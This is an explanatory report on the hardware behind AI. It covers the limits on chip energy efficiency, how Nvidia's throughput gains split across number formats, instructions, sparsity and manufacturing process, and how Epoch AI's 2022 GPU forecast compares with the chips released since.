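Arithmetic accounts for only about a fifth of the 0.71 pJ that the H100 uses per FP16 operation at its rated power and peak throughput. Reading a byte from memory takes 40 pJ. If the chip does 295 operations per byte, the minimum that keeps its arithmetic units busy, that comes to 0.14 pJ per operation, a similar share. When a chatbot writes a single answer in FP16, the chip does one operation per byte, so reading the weights takes about 270 times as much energy as the arithmetic.

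Most of the H100's remaining 0.42 pJ goes to moving data within the chip, distributing the clock signal and handling instructions. A processor must fetch each instruction, decode it and send the right numbers to the right circuit. This takes about as much energy for an instruction that starts one multiplication as for one that starts hundreds. GPUs therefore apply one instruction to many pieces of data, and tensor cores do even more operations per instruction. Even the first generation did 64 multiply-and-add steps per cycle. Once a chip spreads the energy of handling an instruction over hundreds of operations, little more can be saved there.

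The energy used to move data is harder to reduce. To send a bit, a chip charges a wire, so the energy again depends on capacitance and voltage. Capacitance per unit length depends mainly on the shape and spacing of the wires, so it stays the same if a manufacturer shrinks everything in proportion. Ho and colleagues found that it remained at about 2 picofarads per centimetre in industry roadmaps from 2007 to 2022, and the latest roadmap expected no decline over the next 15 years. At 0.7 volts, charging a centimetre of wire stores about 0.5 pJ (½ × 2 × 0.7²), close to the energy listed in the table for sending a bit across a chip.

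Smaller transistors shorten the wires inside an arithmetic unit but not the route across a die, because designers use the space they save for more units and keep the die as large as before. Each shrink therefore reduces the energy used for arithmetic but leaves the energy used to move data long distances almost unchanged, so data movement takes up a growing share of the total. Ho and colleagues cite a 2004 estimate by Magen and colleagues that wires already accounted for about half of switching power.

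Engineers have few ways to improve the wires themselves. Thinner wires have more resistance, which slows the signal. Better insulation between wires could reduce capacitance by at most a factor of about four, and the best insulators are often too brittle to survive manufacturing. Designers can still lower the voltage, put memory closer to the arithmetic units or use each number more often before replacing it.

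### How efficient a conventional chip could get

Physics sets a minimum energy for erasing information. Landauer's principle states that erasing one bit releases at least kT ln 2 of energy, where k is Boltzmann's constant and T is the absolute temperature. At 300 kelvin, about room temperature, this is 2.9 × 10^-21 joules. (Ho and colleagues print 4 × 10^-21, which is roughly kT without the ln 2, but the difference is negligible beside their other uncertainties.)

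Ho and colleagues estimated how close to this minimum a CMOS chip could come. They considered FP4 operations, because shorter formats need less energy, and added the energy for switching transistors to the energy for charging wires:

energy per operation = (switches × energy per switch) + (wires × length × capacitance per length × voltage²)

They left out leakage because modern transistors leak so little that it would hardly change the result, provided the voltage doesn't fall too far. They then chose a plausible range for each quantity in a chip optimised for efficiency:

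| Quantity | Range | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Energy per switch | 3 × 10^-20 to 10^-18 J | Landauer's minimum plus a margin that keeps errors rare |
| Switches per operation | 30 to 3,000 | A simple 4-bit multiplier, with or without overhead |
| Wires charged per operation | 30 to 3,000 | At least one per switch |
| Length of each wire | 12.5 to 190 nm | Five times the smallest plausible transistor width or gate spacing |
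| Capacitance per metre | 2 × 10^-11 to 2 × 10^-10 F | Today's value, or a tenfold improvement |
| Supply voltage | 0.1 to 0.6 V | Low-voltage research and the industry roadmap |

The number of switches comes from a published design for a 4-bit multiplier. Its logic gates need 368 transistors, which Ho and colleagues reduce to 300 because designers can save some by optimising the whole circuit. In a typical chip only about a tenth of the transistors switch in a given cycle, which gives the lower bound of 30. For the upper bound, they assume that control and other overhead bring the total to ten times as many transistors, and that all of them switch.

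The H100 suggests that such overhead is realistic. It has about 148,000 transistors for every FP16 operation it does per cycle, while a bare 16-bit multiplier might need 4,800. Even if only a third of those transistors serve FP16 arithmetic, that is still about ten times as many as the bare multiplier needs.

For example, at the geometric midpoint of each range, an operation needs 300 switches at 1.7 × 10^-19 joules each, or 5.2 × 10^-17 joules. It also charges 300 wires, each 49 nm long, at about 0.24 volts, which takes 5.5 × 10^-17 joules. The total is 1.07 × 10^-16 joules per operation, or 9.3 × 10^15 operations per joule.

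Ho and colleagues instead repeatedly drew random values from all the ranges, allowing for unknown correlations between them. Their central estimate is 4.7 × 10^15 FP4 operations per joule, about half the midpoint figure. It is lower because an operation uses a lot of energy if even one component does, as when a draw combines low-energy switches with high-energy wires. The standard deviation is 0.7 orders of magnitude, a factor of five in either direction.

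This limit is much stricter than Landauer's. If an FP4 operation involved 300 switches and each erased one bit, Landauer's principle would allow 1.2 × 10^18 operations per joule, about 250 times the central estimate. Richard Feynman's 1985 analysis also set a much looser limit. According to Koomey and colleagues, Feynman estimated that computers could become 10^11 times as efficient, and by 2009 they had improved by a factor of only 40,000.

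The central estimate applies only to conventional digital chips. It excludes optical links, analogue circuits, computing inside memory and reversible (adiabatic) circuits, which recover energy that ordinary chips lose as heat. Any of these could in principle exceed that estimate.

The estimate may well be too high for conventional chips. One reason is that it may assume too low a voltage. Ho and colleagues cite an argument that practical chips need at least 0.5 volts to limit leakage and still carry enough current. Using 0.5 volts in the midpoint calculation lowers the result from 9.3 × 10^15 to 3.5 × 10^15.

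The other is main memory, which the model leaves out because it includes only wires inside the arithmetic unit. For a program that does 1,820 FP4 operations per byte, just enough to keep Rubin's arithmetic units busy, reading memory at 40 pJ per byte would by itself limit efficiency to 46 trillion operations per joule. That is only three times Rubin's present figure and a hundredth of the central estimate. To get near the estimate, engineers would have to make memory access use much less energy, or programmers would have to reuse data far more.

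### When chips would reach the limit

To compare their FP4 estimate with the H100's FP16 efficiency, Ho and colleagues assume that the minimum energy for a multiplication grows with the square of the number of bits. An FP16 operation then takes 16 times as much energy as an FP4 operation, so the limit is 2.9 × 10^14 FP16 operations per joule, or 207 times the H100's efficiency. They estimate a 50% chance that improvement stops before that point.

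At a constant growth rate, the time remaining is:

years = ln(room for improvement) / ln(1 + annual growth)

If energy efficiency grows 40% a year, the remaining 207-fold improvement would take 15.9 years (ln 207 / ln 1.4 = 5.33 / 0.336). Conventional chips would then reach the limit in about 2038, counting from the H100's release in 2022. The table shows how this date changes if the growth rate differs or the limit shifts by one standard deviation.

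| Annual growth | 41-fold room | 207-fold room | 1,040-fold room |
|---|---|---|---|
| 29% (Epoch AI's 2.7-year doubling) | 2036 | 2043 | 2049 |
| 40% (Epoch AI's annual rate) | 2033 | 2038 | 2043 |
| 55.4% (top Nvidia GPUs) | 2030 | 2034 | 2038 |

If efficiency grows 40% a year, a tenfold change in the limit moves the date of reaching it by only 6.8 years, so the date is less uncertain than the limit. But the calculation assumes that efficiency keeps growing at that rate until it reaches the limit, then stops. Growth would more likely slow as chips approached the limit, so the slowdown would probably be noticeable before these dates.

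Rubin also shows how much the date depends on the number format. At 40% a year, FP16 efficiency would have risen 3.8-fold between 2022 and 2026, but it rose only 1.2-fold. That leaves room for a further 169-fold gain and moves the date to 2041, assuming that growth returns to 40%. In FP4, Rubin has room for a 309-fold gain, which would last until 2043. The room is larger in FP4 because Rubin does only about nine times as many FP4 operations per joule as FP16 operations, while the limit assumes a ratio of 16. A forecaster who measures growth across changing formats and then applies that rate to the room left in FP16 will predict too early a date for the limit.

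The limit would eventually also affect cost. Ho and colleagues calculate that running an H100 for five years takes about $3,000 of electricity at 10 cents per kilowatt-hour, a tenth of the chip's $30,000 price in 2023. Cheaper chips would make electricity a larger share of the total cost. Even if chips were free, a dollar would pay for at most about 10^22 FP16 operations at the same electricity price and the central estimate of the limit.

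## Chip design and number formats: gains the three curves do not explain

From 2012 to 2024, the transistor count of Nvidia's leading data-centre chips rose 29-fold, while their peak throughput for AI rose about 5,000-fold. The K20X of 2012 did 3.94 trillion operations per second, and large chips of its generation had 7.1 billion transistors, according to slides from Georgia Tech (2024). The B200 of 2024 has 208 billion transistors and a headline throughput of 20,000 trillion operations per second. Peak throughput per transistor therefore rose about 170-fold. A faster clock accounts for a little of this gain, but most of it comes from shorter number formats and circuits designed for matrix multiplication.

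### Dally's breakdown

Bill Dally, Nvidia's chief scientist, broke a 1,000-fold gain over ten years into factors in *Hardware for Deep Learning* (2023). He extended the breakdown to the B200 in *DL Efficiency Through Technology* (2024).

| Factor | K20X to H100 | K20X to B200 |
|---|---|---|
| Number formats | 16 | 32 |
| Complex instructions | 12.5 | 12.5 |
| Manufacturing process | 2.5 | 3 |
| Sparsity | 2 | 2 |
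| Die size (two dies instead of one) | | 2 |
| Product | 1,000 | 4,800 |
| Gain in listed throughput | 1,015 | 5,076 |

The products match the listed gains well, given that Dally's factors are approximate. But the operations being compared are not the same. Each chip's figure uses the fastest format and method that it offers:

| Chip | Operation counted | Trillion per second | Growth factor |
|---|---|---|---|
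| K20X (2012) | FP32 | 3.94 | |
| M40 (2015) | FP32 | 6.84 | 1.7 |
| P100 (2016) | FP16 | 21.2 | 3.1 |
| V100 (2017) | FP16, tensor cores | 125 | 5.9 |
| Q8000 (2018) | 8-bit integers, tensor cores | 261 | 2.1 |
| A100 (2020) | 8-bit integers, with sparsity | 1,248 | 4.8 |
| H100 (2022) | FP8, with sparsity | 4,000 | 3.2 |
| B200 (2024) | FP4, with sparsity | 20,000 | 5.0 |

Dally's 2024 slides also give a 1,250-fold gain in energy efficiency. With the 5,000-fold gain in throughput, this implies that power rose about fourfold. Nvidia rates the K20X at 235 watts and the B200 at 1,000, which is consistent with that estimate. Power doubled once because the B200 has a second die, and again because each die uses about twice as much power.

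The breakdown does not list power per die separately, so the other factors must include it. Without die size, they multiply to 2,400. A forecaster who treated the full 2,400 as an efficiency gain would overestimate that gain by a factor of about two.

### Shorter numbers

To multiply two numbers, a circuit combines every bit of one with every bit of the other, then adds up the results, so the work grows roughly with the square of the number of bits. In the 45 nm figures that Dally uses, multiplying two 32-bit integers takes 3.1 picojoules, about 16 times the 0.2 picojoules needed for two 8-bit integers. The larger multiplier also takes up 12 times the area. Addition takes less work, and that work grows only in proportion to the number of bits.

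In a May 2026 lecture in Singapore, transcribed in *NUS120 Distinguished Speaker Series* (2026), Dally credited the move from FP32 to FP16 with a factor of four and the move to 8 bits with another four. He described the gain from moving to 4 bits as "almost 4x", but the total of 32 leaves only a factor of two for it. The B200's throughput also doubles from FP8 to FP4.

Very short formats work only if developers choose carefully which values to represent. Four bits can represent only 16 values. In Dally's example, a model's weights range from −0.8 to 0.8, but most are close to zero. Spreading the 16 values over the whole range leaves wide gaps where most weights lie. It is better to clip the range at ±0.2 and round weights outside it to the nearest limit. This represents the many small weights more accurately, at the expense of the few outliers. According to Dally, the best clipping point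 makes four bits almost as accurate as six.

Nvidia's 4-bit format, NVFP4, gives each group of 16 numbers its own 8-bit scale factor, which adapts the range to that group. The scale factor adds half a bit per number, for a total of 4.5 bits.

### Bigger instructions

Dally puts the energy overhead of each GPU instruction at about 30 picojoules, again at 45 nm. Adding this overhead to the energy for arithmetic shows why larger instructions help:

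| Instruction | Operations | Arithmetic | Total energy | Energy per operation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One FP16 multiply-and-add | 2 | 1.5 pJ | 31.5 pJ | 15.8 pJ |
| Four multiply-and-adds | 8 | 6 pJ | 36 pJ | 4.5 pJ |
| Multiplying two 4 × 4 matrices | 128 | 110 pJ | 140 pJ | 1.1 pJ |

The matrix instruction that tensor cores carry out uses about 14 times less energy per operation than the single multiply-and-add, close to Dally's factor of 12.5.

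The V100 is the clearest evidence that this works in real chips. It had 38% more transistors than the P100, at nearly the same density, and Nvidia rated both chips at 300 watts. But its FP16 throughput was 5.9 times as high (see the table above), mostly because of the new tensor cores.

Dally puts the instruction overhead of current GPUs at about 11%, so eliminating it entirely would save only about a tenth of the energy.

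### Skipping zeros

Many of a neural network's weights are close to zero, and a developer can set them to exactly zero with little loss of accuracy. Chips could then skip the multiplications that involve those weights, but irregular patterns of zeros are hard for hardware to exploit. Nvidia's solution, introduced with the A100, requires at least two zeros in every group of four weights. The developer prunes the model to fit this pattern and retrains it so that the remaining weights compensate. The chip stores only the nonzero weights and their positions, which it uses to select the matching inputs.

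Skipping operations doubles the number that Nvidia lists, because the listed figure includes the skipped ones. A developer who runs an unpruned model gets no benefit. For such a model, the gain from the K20X to the B200 is about 2,500-fold.

### Why the factors have no unique values

Dally explained in the lecture that the factor of three for the manufacturing process measures the gain in performance per watt. The number of transistors per die rose much more, about 15-fold. The spacing of the metal wires shrank by slightly less than a factor of three, although the process names, 28 nm and 4 nm, suggest a factor of seven.

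Starting from transistor counts gives a different breakdown of the same total. The second column below also uses the usual rule that halving the number of bits doubles throughput, so the three halvings from FP32 to FP4 give a factor of 8.

| Factor, K20X to B200 | Dally | From transistor counts |
|---|---|---|
| Process (or transistors per die) | 3 | 14.6 |
| Number of dies | 2 | 2 |
| Number formats | 32 | 8 |
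| Sparsity | 2 | 2 |
| Instructions (or everything else, including the clock) | 12.5 | 10.9 |

Dally's process factor suits a chip limited by power, while the 14.6 suits one limited by area, so neither column is wrong. But combining the 14.6 from one column with the 32 from the other would make the total gain several times too large.

The factors also depend on the order in which Nvidia made the changes. By Dally's figures, an FP32 multiply-and-add takes 4.6 picojoules and an FP16 one takes 1.5. With 30 picojoules of overhead on each, switching to FP16 saves only 9% of the total energy. If the chip does 64 multiply-and-adds per instruction, switching saves 61%. Shorter formats therefore saved a much larger share of the energy once larger instructions had reduced the overhead, so any division of the credit between the two is partly arbitrary.

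### Huang's law

The Chip Letter's *There's a new law going on* traces Huang's law to a 2018 speech in which Nvidia's Jensen Huang said that GPUs had made molecular simulations 25 times as fast in five years, when Moore's law would have made them 10 times as fast. The magazine IEEE Spectrum then coined the name.

Huang's law has never had a fixed definition. Huang's original example, the speed of a scientific program, implies a doubling every 1.1 years. *Heeding Huang's Law*, Merritt's article on Nvidia's blog, applies the name to Dally's 1,000-fold gain in peak throughput over ten years. Nvidia's 2024 version is the 1,000-fold gain in eight years from the P100 in FP16 to the B200 in sparse FP4.

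*How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* criticises this version for using only five GPUs and mixing number formats. This version implies growth of 138% a year, while the highest rate Del Sozzo and colleagues found was 73%, for FP16 with sparsity.

Shorter number formats contribute a factor of four to the 1,000-fold gain, and sparsity and the second die contribute a factor of two each. That leaves a factor of about 66 in eight years. The starting point also matters, because the P100 was the last major data-centre chip before tensor cores. From the V100 to the B200, FP16 throughput per die without sparsity rose only tenfold in seven years. It doubled every 2.1 years, compared with every 0.8 years for the 1,000-fold gain.

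Merritt reports that Dally expected Huang's law to continue. Both work for Nvidia, which benefits if customers expect rapid improvement.

### How much design contributes when transistors stop improving

If better design can keep replacing better transistors, the slowdown in manufacturing matters less. Fuchs and Wentzlaff (2019), in *The Accelerator Wall*, tested this idea by dividing each chip's gain into two parts:

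total gain = gain from the physical budget × specialisation return

The physical budget covers a chip's transistor count, manufacturing process, clock and power. Fuchs and Wentzlaff used the data sheets of 1,612 CPUs and 1,001 GPUs to estimate the performance this budget allows, or the chip's physical potential. The specialisation return is the chip's total gain divided by its gain in physical potential, and it measures how much better designers and programmers used the budget. A chip with twice the throughput and twice the physical potential of its predecessor has a return of 1, which means the larger budget accounts for the whole gain.

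They found high returns only in the youngest field, which was image recognition on FPGAs, chips whose circuits users can reconfigure:

| Application | Gain in throughput | Specialisation return | Further gain projected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Video decoding on ASICs | up to 64 | about 1 or less | 3–130 |
| Game graphics on GPUs | 13–16 | 1.0–1.6 | 1.4–2.5 |
| Image recognition (AlexNet) on FPGAs | about 24 | up to 6 | 2.1–3.4 |
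| Bitcoin mining on ASICs | about 600 per unit of area | about 2 | 2–20 |

Bitcoin mining shows the pattern most clearly. The best mining ASICs did about 600,000 times as much work per unit of chip area as Fuchs and Wentzlaff's baseline CPU. Most of the gain from specialisation came with the switch to ASICs. Later ASICs improved mainly because manufacturers moved them quickly to newer processes.

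Fuchs and Wentzlaff argue that this pattern is general. There are only so many ways to arrange a given calculation on a fixed number of transistors, and as they wrote in a post for SIGARCH, "Optimization gains are non-recurring." Many successful designs also work by running more units in parallel, which requires more transistors. They conclude that once transistor budgets stop growing, progress must slow until designers run out of improvements. They call this limit the accelerator wall.

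Their projected gains are much less certain than their argument. They assumed that 5 nm would be the last process node, which it wasn't. The upper projection comes from fitting a straight line to the best chips and the lower from fitting a logarithmic curve, and for video decoding the two differ by a factor of more than 40. The study also measured GPUs by their speed in games, which doesn't show the benefit of tensor cores for AI.

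Dividing throughput growth by transistor growth, a simplified version of their method, gives mixed results for Nvidia's AI chips. All throughput figures are for FP16 without sparsity.

| Step | Transistors | Throughput | Throughput per transistor |
|---|---|---|---|
| P100 to V100 | 1.38 | 5.9 | 4.3 |
| V100 to A100 | 2.57 | 2.5 | 0.97 |
| A100 to H100 | 1.48 | 3.2 | 2.1 |
| H100 to B200 | 2.60 | 2.5 | 0.97 |
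| B200 to Rubin | 1.62 | 1.6 | 0.99 |

Nvidia gained a lot from design twice, when it introduced tensor cores and when it doubled the work each one does per cycle in the H100. A faster clock also contributed to the H100's gain. In the other three steps, FP16 throughput grew no faster than the number of transistors. This fits the argument that design gains come from occasional redesigns instead of accumulating steadily. Nvidia is still finding design gains, though. From the B200 to Rubin, FP4 throughput rose 3.5-fold, more than twice as much as the transistor count, because Nvidia concentrated its redesign on short formats.

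### What a newer process adds to AI workloads

*Defying Moore*, a later study in Communications of the ACM, gives design a larger role. It estimates that moving an AI chip from 12 nm to 3 nm without changing its area would speed up typical workloads by at most 2.9 times, and that moving from 7 nm to 3 nm would speed them up by only 1.45 times.

The researchers divided the running time of a workload into work limited by arithmetic, by memory bandwidth and by latency, then applied a version of Amdahl's law. For a language model, they took the shares to be 64%, 26% and 10%:

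- Arithmetic becomes 14.5 times as fast, because 6.7 times as many units fit on the chip and each runs 2.2 times as fast. Its share of the original time falls from 0.64 to 0.04.
- Memory bandwidth stays the same, since chip makers can connect fast memory to older chips too. Its share stays at 0.26.
- Latency-limited work becomes about 2.6 times as fast, if its speed grows with the square root of density. Its share falls from 0.10 to 0.04.

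The new total is 0.34 of the original time, a speedup of 2.9. Memory accounts for most of the remaining time, so even infinitely fast arithmetic would raise the speedup only to 3.8, assuming memory were the only remaining limit. The optimistic clock assumption has little effect, because the speedup is still 2.5 with no increase in clock speed.

The result depends much more on the share of time spent on arithmetic. If arithmetic takes 90% of the time and the other two take 5% each, the same formula gives a speedup of 7.6. Large training runs do far more arithmetic per byte than chatbots writing single answers, so some AI workloads could speed up by more than 2.9 times. The model's predictions were also higher than the measured gains in most of the researchers' tests. For example, it predicted that the A100 would run one recommendation system 1.8 times as fast as the V100, but the measured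 speedup was 1.2.

To estimate what design could contribute, the researchers simulated Galileo, a 12 nm chip specialised for AI. One version had about the same peak throughput as the 7 nm A100 and 59% of its area. In the simulation, it was 2.5 times as fast at running models and 2.2 times as fast at training them, with at least six times the power efficiency. A larger version was 1.4 times as fast as the 5 nm H100 at running models and 1.1 times as fast at training them. It was slower than the H100 at training the language model BERT, where the H100 benefited from FP8.

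On these numbers, a better design brings a larger gain than the move from 7 nm to 3 nm. But Galileo exists only as a simulation, while the Nvidia results come from real chips running real software. Galileo's advantage over the A100 also comes from keeping its arithmetic units busier, and utilisation can't rise above 100%. The study is therefore evidence that designers had not exhausted the possible gains, but it doesn't show that they can keep finding new ones at a steady rate. In that respect it is compatible with Fuchs and Wentzlaff's argument.

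In *Area Bloating and the Future of Specialization*, Yu and Wentzlaff (2026) model the next eight process nodes, from 3 nm to A1.8 (nominally 0.18 nm). They estimate that if designers kept using current methods as transistors shrink more slowly, chips would need at least 78 times as much area to match past performance gains, and would cost at least 117 times as much to manufacture. At 78 times its area, an 800-square-millimetre chip would fill almost an entire wafer.

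These figures describe what continuing as before would require, so they are a reason to expect slower progress or different designs. Stacking silicon would provide more area, and Yu and Wentzlaff find that liquid cooling could keep a limited number of layers running without dark silicon. They also suggest accelerators that users can reconfigure for several tasks, so that a chip doesn't need a separate block for each task.

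### What remains below four bits

Nvidia went from 32 bits to 4 in three halvings. Two more would reach a single bit, so if each doubles throughput, at most a factor of four remains. In the Singapore lecture, Dally expected formats to go "quite a bit less than four bits" and said coding methods can store values in less than one bit on average. Such methods save memory, but a chip would still have to decode the values before doing arithmetic on them.

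The most developed approach below four bits uses ternary weights, which can only be −1, 0 or 1. A choice among three values carries log₂(3) ≈ 1.58 bits of information, but each weight usually takes up two bits. The chip doesn't need to multiply, because it can add the input, subtract it or do nothing, as *FairyFuse* (2026) explains.

Models trained this way can be about as good as ordinary ones. *Hardware Generation and Exploration of Lookup Table-Based Accelerators for 1.58-bit LLM Inference* (2026) lists accuracy changes ranging from a 1% gain to a 6.2% loss, with the gap shrinking for larger models. But the largest open model in the best-known family, BitNet b1.58, has only about 2 billion parameters, so the method remains largely unproven at the size of leading models.

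Today's chips also gain little arithmetic speed from ternary weights. GPUs have no circuits for them, so they convert the weights to a longer format before using them. The intermediate values that the weights are multiplied by usually stay at 8 to 16 bits. *BitPrefill* (2026) describes software that shortens these values to 4 bits so that ordinary tensor cores can multiply 4-bit integers, which are no shorter than NVFP4 numbers.

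For now, two-bit weights mainly save memory. They take up less than half the space of NVFP4 weights, which use 4.5 bits each. A chatbot whose speed is limited by reading weights could therefore write up to 2.25 times as fast with no increase in peak throughput.

Designers can also represent numbers more accurately with the same number of bits. Logarithmic formats store a number as a power of two with a fractional exponent, so a chip can multiply two numbers by adding their exponents. In Dally's 4-bit example, the largest rounding error is 9% for the logarithmic format, 13% for floating point and 33% for integers. Addition is harder in logarithmic formats, but a chip can group the values, add up thousands of them and then convert only once. Logarithmic formats are not widely used because floating point is nearly as accurate and much more familiar.

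Dally estimated in his 2024 slides that better sparsity, number formats and data movement could together make hardware about ten times as efficient, a small gain compared with the 1,250-fold improvement of the previous twelve years. A research chip from Nvidia suggests that this is feasible. The 5 nm chip reached 95.6 trillion 4-bit operations per joule when half of its inputs were zero, about six times Rubin's peak efficiency. But it ran at only 0.46 volts, where circuits are slow, so a full-sized chip built the same way would need far more area to match Rubin's throughput.

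### Whether an FP4 operation equals an FP16 operation

How operations are counted changes the measured rate of progress by a factor of two. The table compares the H100 with Rubin in trillions of operations per second, without sparsity.

| Measure | H100 (2022) | Rubin (2026) | Growth | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FP16 operations | 989 | 4,000 | 4.0 | 2.0 years |
| Operations × bits, best format | 15,800 | 140,000 | 8.8 | 1.3 years |
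| Operations in the shortest format | 1,979 | 35,000 | 17.7 | 1.0 year |

Multiplying operations by their bit width counts an FP4 operation as a quarter of an FP16 one. US export controls use this measure, under the name total processing performance, and regulate each chip by its highest score in any format. But the measure describes how much data the arithmetic units process, not how useful the results are.

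A forecaster who wants to know what developers can do with a chip should count low-precision operations by the higher-precision work they replace. If a model gives equally good answers in FP4 and FP16, each FP4 operation should count as much as an FP16 operation. The chip's FP4 throughput is irrelevant to calculations that need FP16.

Most workloads mix short and long number formats, and a small share of operations in the longer format can take up much of the time. If 90% of a program's operations can run in FP4 and the rest need FP16, Rubin can do at most about 19,700 trillion operations per second (1 / (0.9 / 35,000 + 0.1 / 4,000)), or 56% of its FP4 peak. If developers later moved the last tenth to FP4, they would get a one-time 1.8-fold increase in throughput without any change to the chip.

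## Combining the parts into a forecast of a single chip

Forecasting a whole chip requires a rule for combining the trends in its parts. In 2022, Marius Hobbhahn and Tamay Besiroglu combined two models in Epoch AI's *Predicting GPU Performance* to forecast a GPU's peak FP32 throughput without tensor cores. The performance model estimates throughput from a GPU's features, such as its number of cores, and the feature model extends the trend in each feature until it reaches a physical limit. They fitted both models to 1,948 GPUs released between 2006 and 2021 and concluded that progress in conventional GPUs would stop between 2027 and 2035.

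### How 21 features became two

The dataset covered about 150 features of CPUs and GPUs. Hobbhahn and Besiroglu picked 21 that might plausibly help to predict throughput, then narrowed them down in four steps:

- They dropped every feature whose correlation with throughput was between −0.5 and 0.5, which left 16.
- They fitted a straight line to the logarithm of each feature over time. If the line explained less than 30% of the variation, they dropped the feature, because they could not extrapolate it reliably. Nine remained.
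- They kept only features that could cause higher throughput. Transistor count went because they saw it as a result of smaller transistors, and compute units went because these are groups of cores. They also dropped shading units, which they took to be special graphics circuits. That left core count, process size, clock frequency, memory bandwidth, memory clock and memory size.
- They compared combinations of these six using the Bayesian information criterion (BIC), a score that rewards a close fit and penalises every extra variable. Lower scores are better, and core count with process size had the lowest.

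"Core" has a narrower meaning for GPUs than for CPUs. HWCooling's *Blackwell* points out that Nvidia's CUDA core is one lane of a larger unit, which is closer to a real core. Each lane typically does one multiply-and-add per cycle. Shading units are the same lanes under another name, and TechPowerUp's *NVIDIA GeForce RTX 5090* lists 21,760 of each. Dropping shading units was therefore harmless, although the stated reason was wrong.

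### The equation and its growth rate

The fitted performance model is:

log₁₀(FLOP/s) = 10.07 + 0.919 × log₁₀(cores) − 0.397 × log₁₀(process size in nm)

The A100, for example, has 6,912 cores and a process size of 7 nm. The equation gives 10.07 + 3.53 − 0.34 = 13.26, or about 18 trillion FLOP/s. The chip's listed figure is 19.5 trillion.

Because both sides of the equation are logarithms, the coefficients work as exponents. Doubling the number of cores multiplies the estimate by 1.89 (2^0.919), and halving the process size multiplies it by 1.32 (2^0.397).

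In the feature model, the logarithm of core count rises by 0.111 a year and that of process size falls by 0.063. Cores therefore grow 29% a year, while process size shrinks 14%. Combining these trends with the coefficients gives the growth in throughput:

0.919 × 0.111 + 0.397 × 0.063 = 0.102 + 0.025 = 0.127 a year

This is growth of 34% a year (10^0.127 = 1.34), or a doubling every 2.4 years. Cores account for four-fifths of it.

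These rates describe typical GPUs, but the main forecast is for the fastest ones, whose throughput doubled every 2.69 years. Hobbhahn and Besiroglu suggest that the fastest GPUs had already become harder to improve, while typical ones were still catching up.

### Two limits and a ceiling

In the feature model, process size can't fall below a minimum. Nobody knows the right minimum, so Hobbhahn and Besiroglu drew it at random from a distribution with a median of 1.5 nm. Almost all of the distribution's values are between 0.7 nm and 3 nm, and the lower figure is a little more than the width of a silicon atom.

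Once transistors stop shrinking, designers can still fit more cores on a chip by using fewer transistors per core. GPUs in the dataset had between 600,000 and 40 million transistors per core, and those used for large machine-learning experiments had 2.6 to 12 million. The forecast again uses a distribution for the minimum, with a median of about 1.35 million transistors per core.

To project the fastest GPUs, the researchers used quantile regression, which fits a line near the edge of the data instead of through the middle. For process size they used the 5th percentile, since smaller is better. For core count they chose at random among the 80th, 85th, 90th and 95th percentiles, whose fitted lines have different slopes. They repeated the projection 1,000 times with new random values.

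In every simulated path, throughput growth slows when process size reaches its minimum (median date 2030) and stops when the number of transistors per core reaches its minimum (median date 2033). Throughput then stays at a ceiling of 10^14 to 10^15 FLOP/s.

The ceiling depends on which GPUs the researchers extrapolate, so physical limits alone do not set it. When they projected the median GPU with the same limits, they got a ceiling of 3 × 10^14 to 5 × 10^15, with median dates of 2034 and 2039. They acknowledge the problem, attribute it to the steeper trend of the median GPU, and trust the forecast for the fastest GPUs more.

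Their conversion of the ceiling into price-performance also contains an error. They give 10^22 to 10^23 FLOP per dollar, assuming that buyers use a GPU for three years. But that is roughly the total FLOP a chip at the ceiling would do in three years (about 95 million seconds), so the figure is right only if the chip costs one dollar. At the RTX 5090's launch price of $1,999, the range would be about 5 × 10^18 to 5 × 10^19 FLOP per dollar.

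### Chips released since the forecast

Later chips can be used to test the equation, the growth rate and the limits separately. The table below tests the equation using FP32 throughput without tensor cores, in trillions of FLOP/s. The core counts for the V100 and A100 come from *H100 white paper*, the H100's from TweakTown's *NVIDIA H100 GPU full details*, and the count for AMD's MI300X from HMC Tech's *AMD Instinct MI355X vs AMD Instinct MI300X Full Specs*. Rubin's count is estimated by multiplying its 224 processor blocks by the 128 cores per block that Nvidia lists for the previous generation.

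The table lists Nvidia's 4N process as 5 nm, following TechPowerUp. For AMD chips that mix two processes, it uses the smaller number.

| GPU | Cores | Process size | Predicted | Listed | Listed ÷ predicted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| V100 (2017) | 5,120 | 12 nm | 11 | 15.7 | 1.4 |
| A100 (2020) | 6,912 | 7 nm | 18 | 19.5 | 1.1 |
| H100 (2022) | 16,896 | 5 nm | 47 | 67 | 1.4 |
| MI300X (2023) | 19,456 | 5 nm | 54 | 163 | 3.0 |
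| RTX 5090 (2025) | 21,760 | 5 nm | 59 | 105 | 1.8 |
| MI355X (2025) | 16,384 | 3 nm | 56 | 157 | 2.8 |
| Rubin (2026) | 28,672 | 3 nm | 94 | 130 | 1.4 |

The equation's estimate is too low for every chip, but for Nvidia's data-centre chips the error is no larger than it was for the V100, which came out before the forecast. Most of the error for Nvidia's chips comes from clock speed. The estimate for the RTX 5090 would be right if the chip ran at 1.37 GHz, but its boost clock is 2.41 GHz.

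AMD's chips pose a different problem because what AMD counts as a core changed between generations. *AMD Instinct MI300X Generative AI Accelerator and Platform Architecture* (Smith and Alla, 2024) lists 256 FP32 operations per cycle for each of the MI300X's compute units, twice as many as in its predecessor. AMD still counted 64 cores per unit, so each core did four operations per cycle instead of two. Counting each MI300X core as two would reduce the chip's ratio from 3.0 to 1.6.

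Even that correction is difficult for AMD's newest chip, the MI455X, because AMD lists 256 "work group processors" but not the number of cores. Chips and Cheese's *AMD's Instinct MI455X* confirms that the company has changed the unit it counts. The chip's listed throughput and clock imply about 65,500 cores if each core does two operations per cycle, or half as many if each does four. The equation estimates 236 trillion FLOP/s with the larger count and 125 trillion with the smaller one, compared with the listed 315 trillion.

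The growth rate has been more accurate. Starting from the H100's 67 trillion in 2022, a doubling every 2.69 years gives 188 trillion in 2026, between Rubin's 130 trillion and the MI455X's 315 trillion. Those two figures are far apart, but the forecast is within a factor of two of both, which is a respectable result after four years.

The predicted ceiling has not been proven wrong either, though leading chips are already within its range. The MI300X passed 100 trillion FP32 operations per second in 2023. If the best FP32 throughput keeps doubling every 2.69 years from the MI455X's level, it will pass 1,000 trillion around the start of 2031.

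### What the forecast left out

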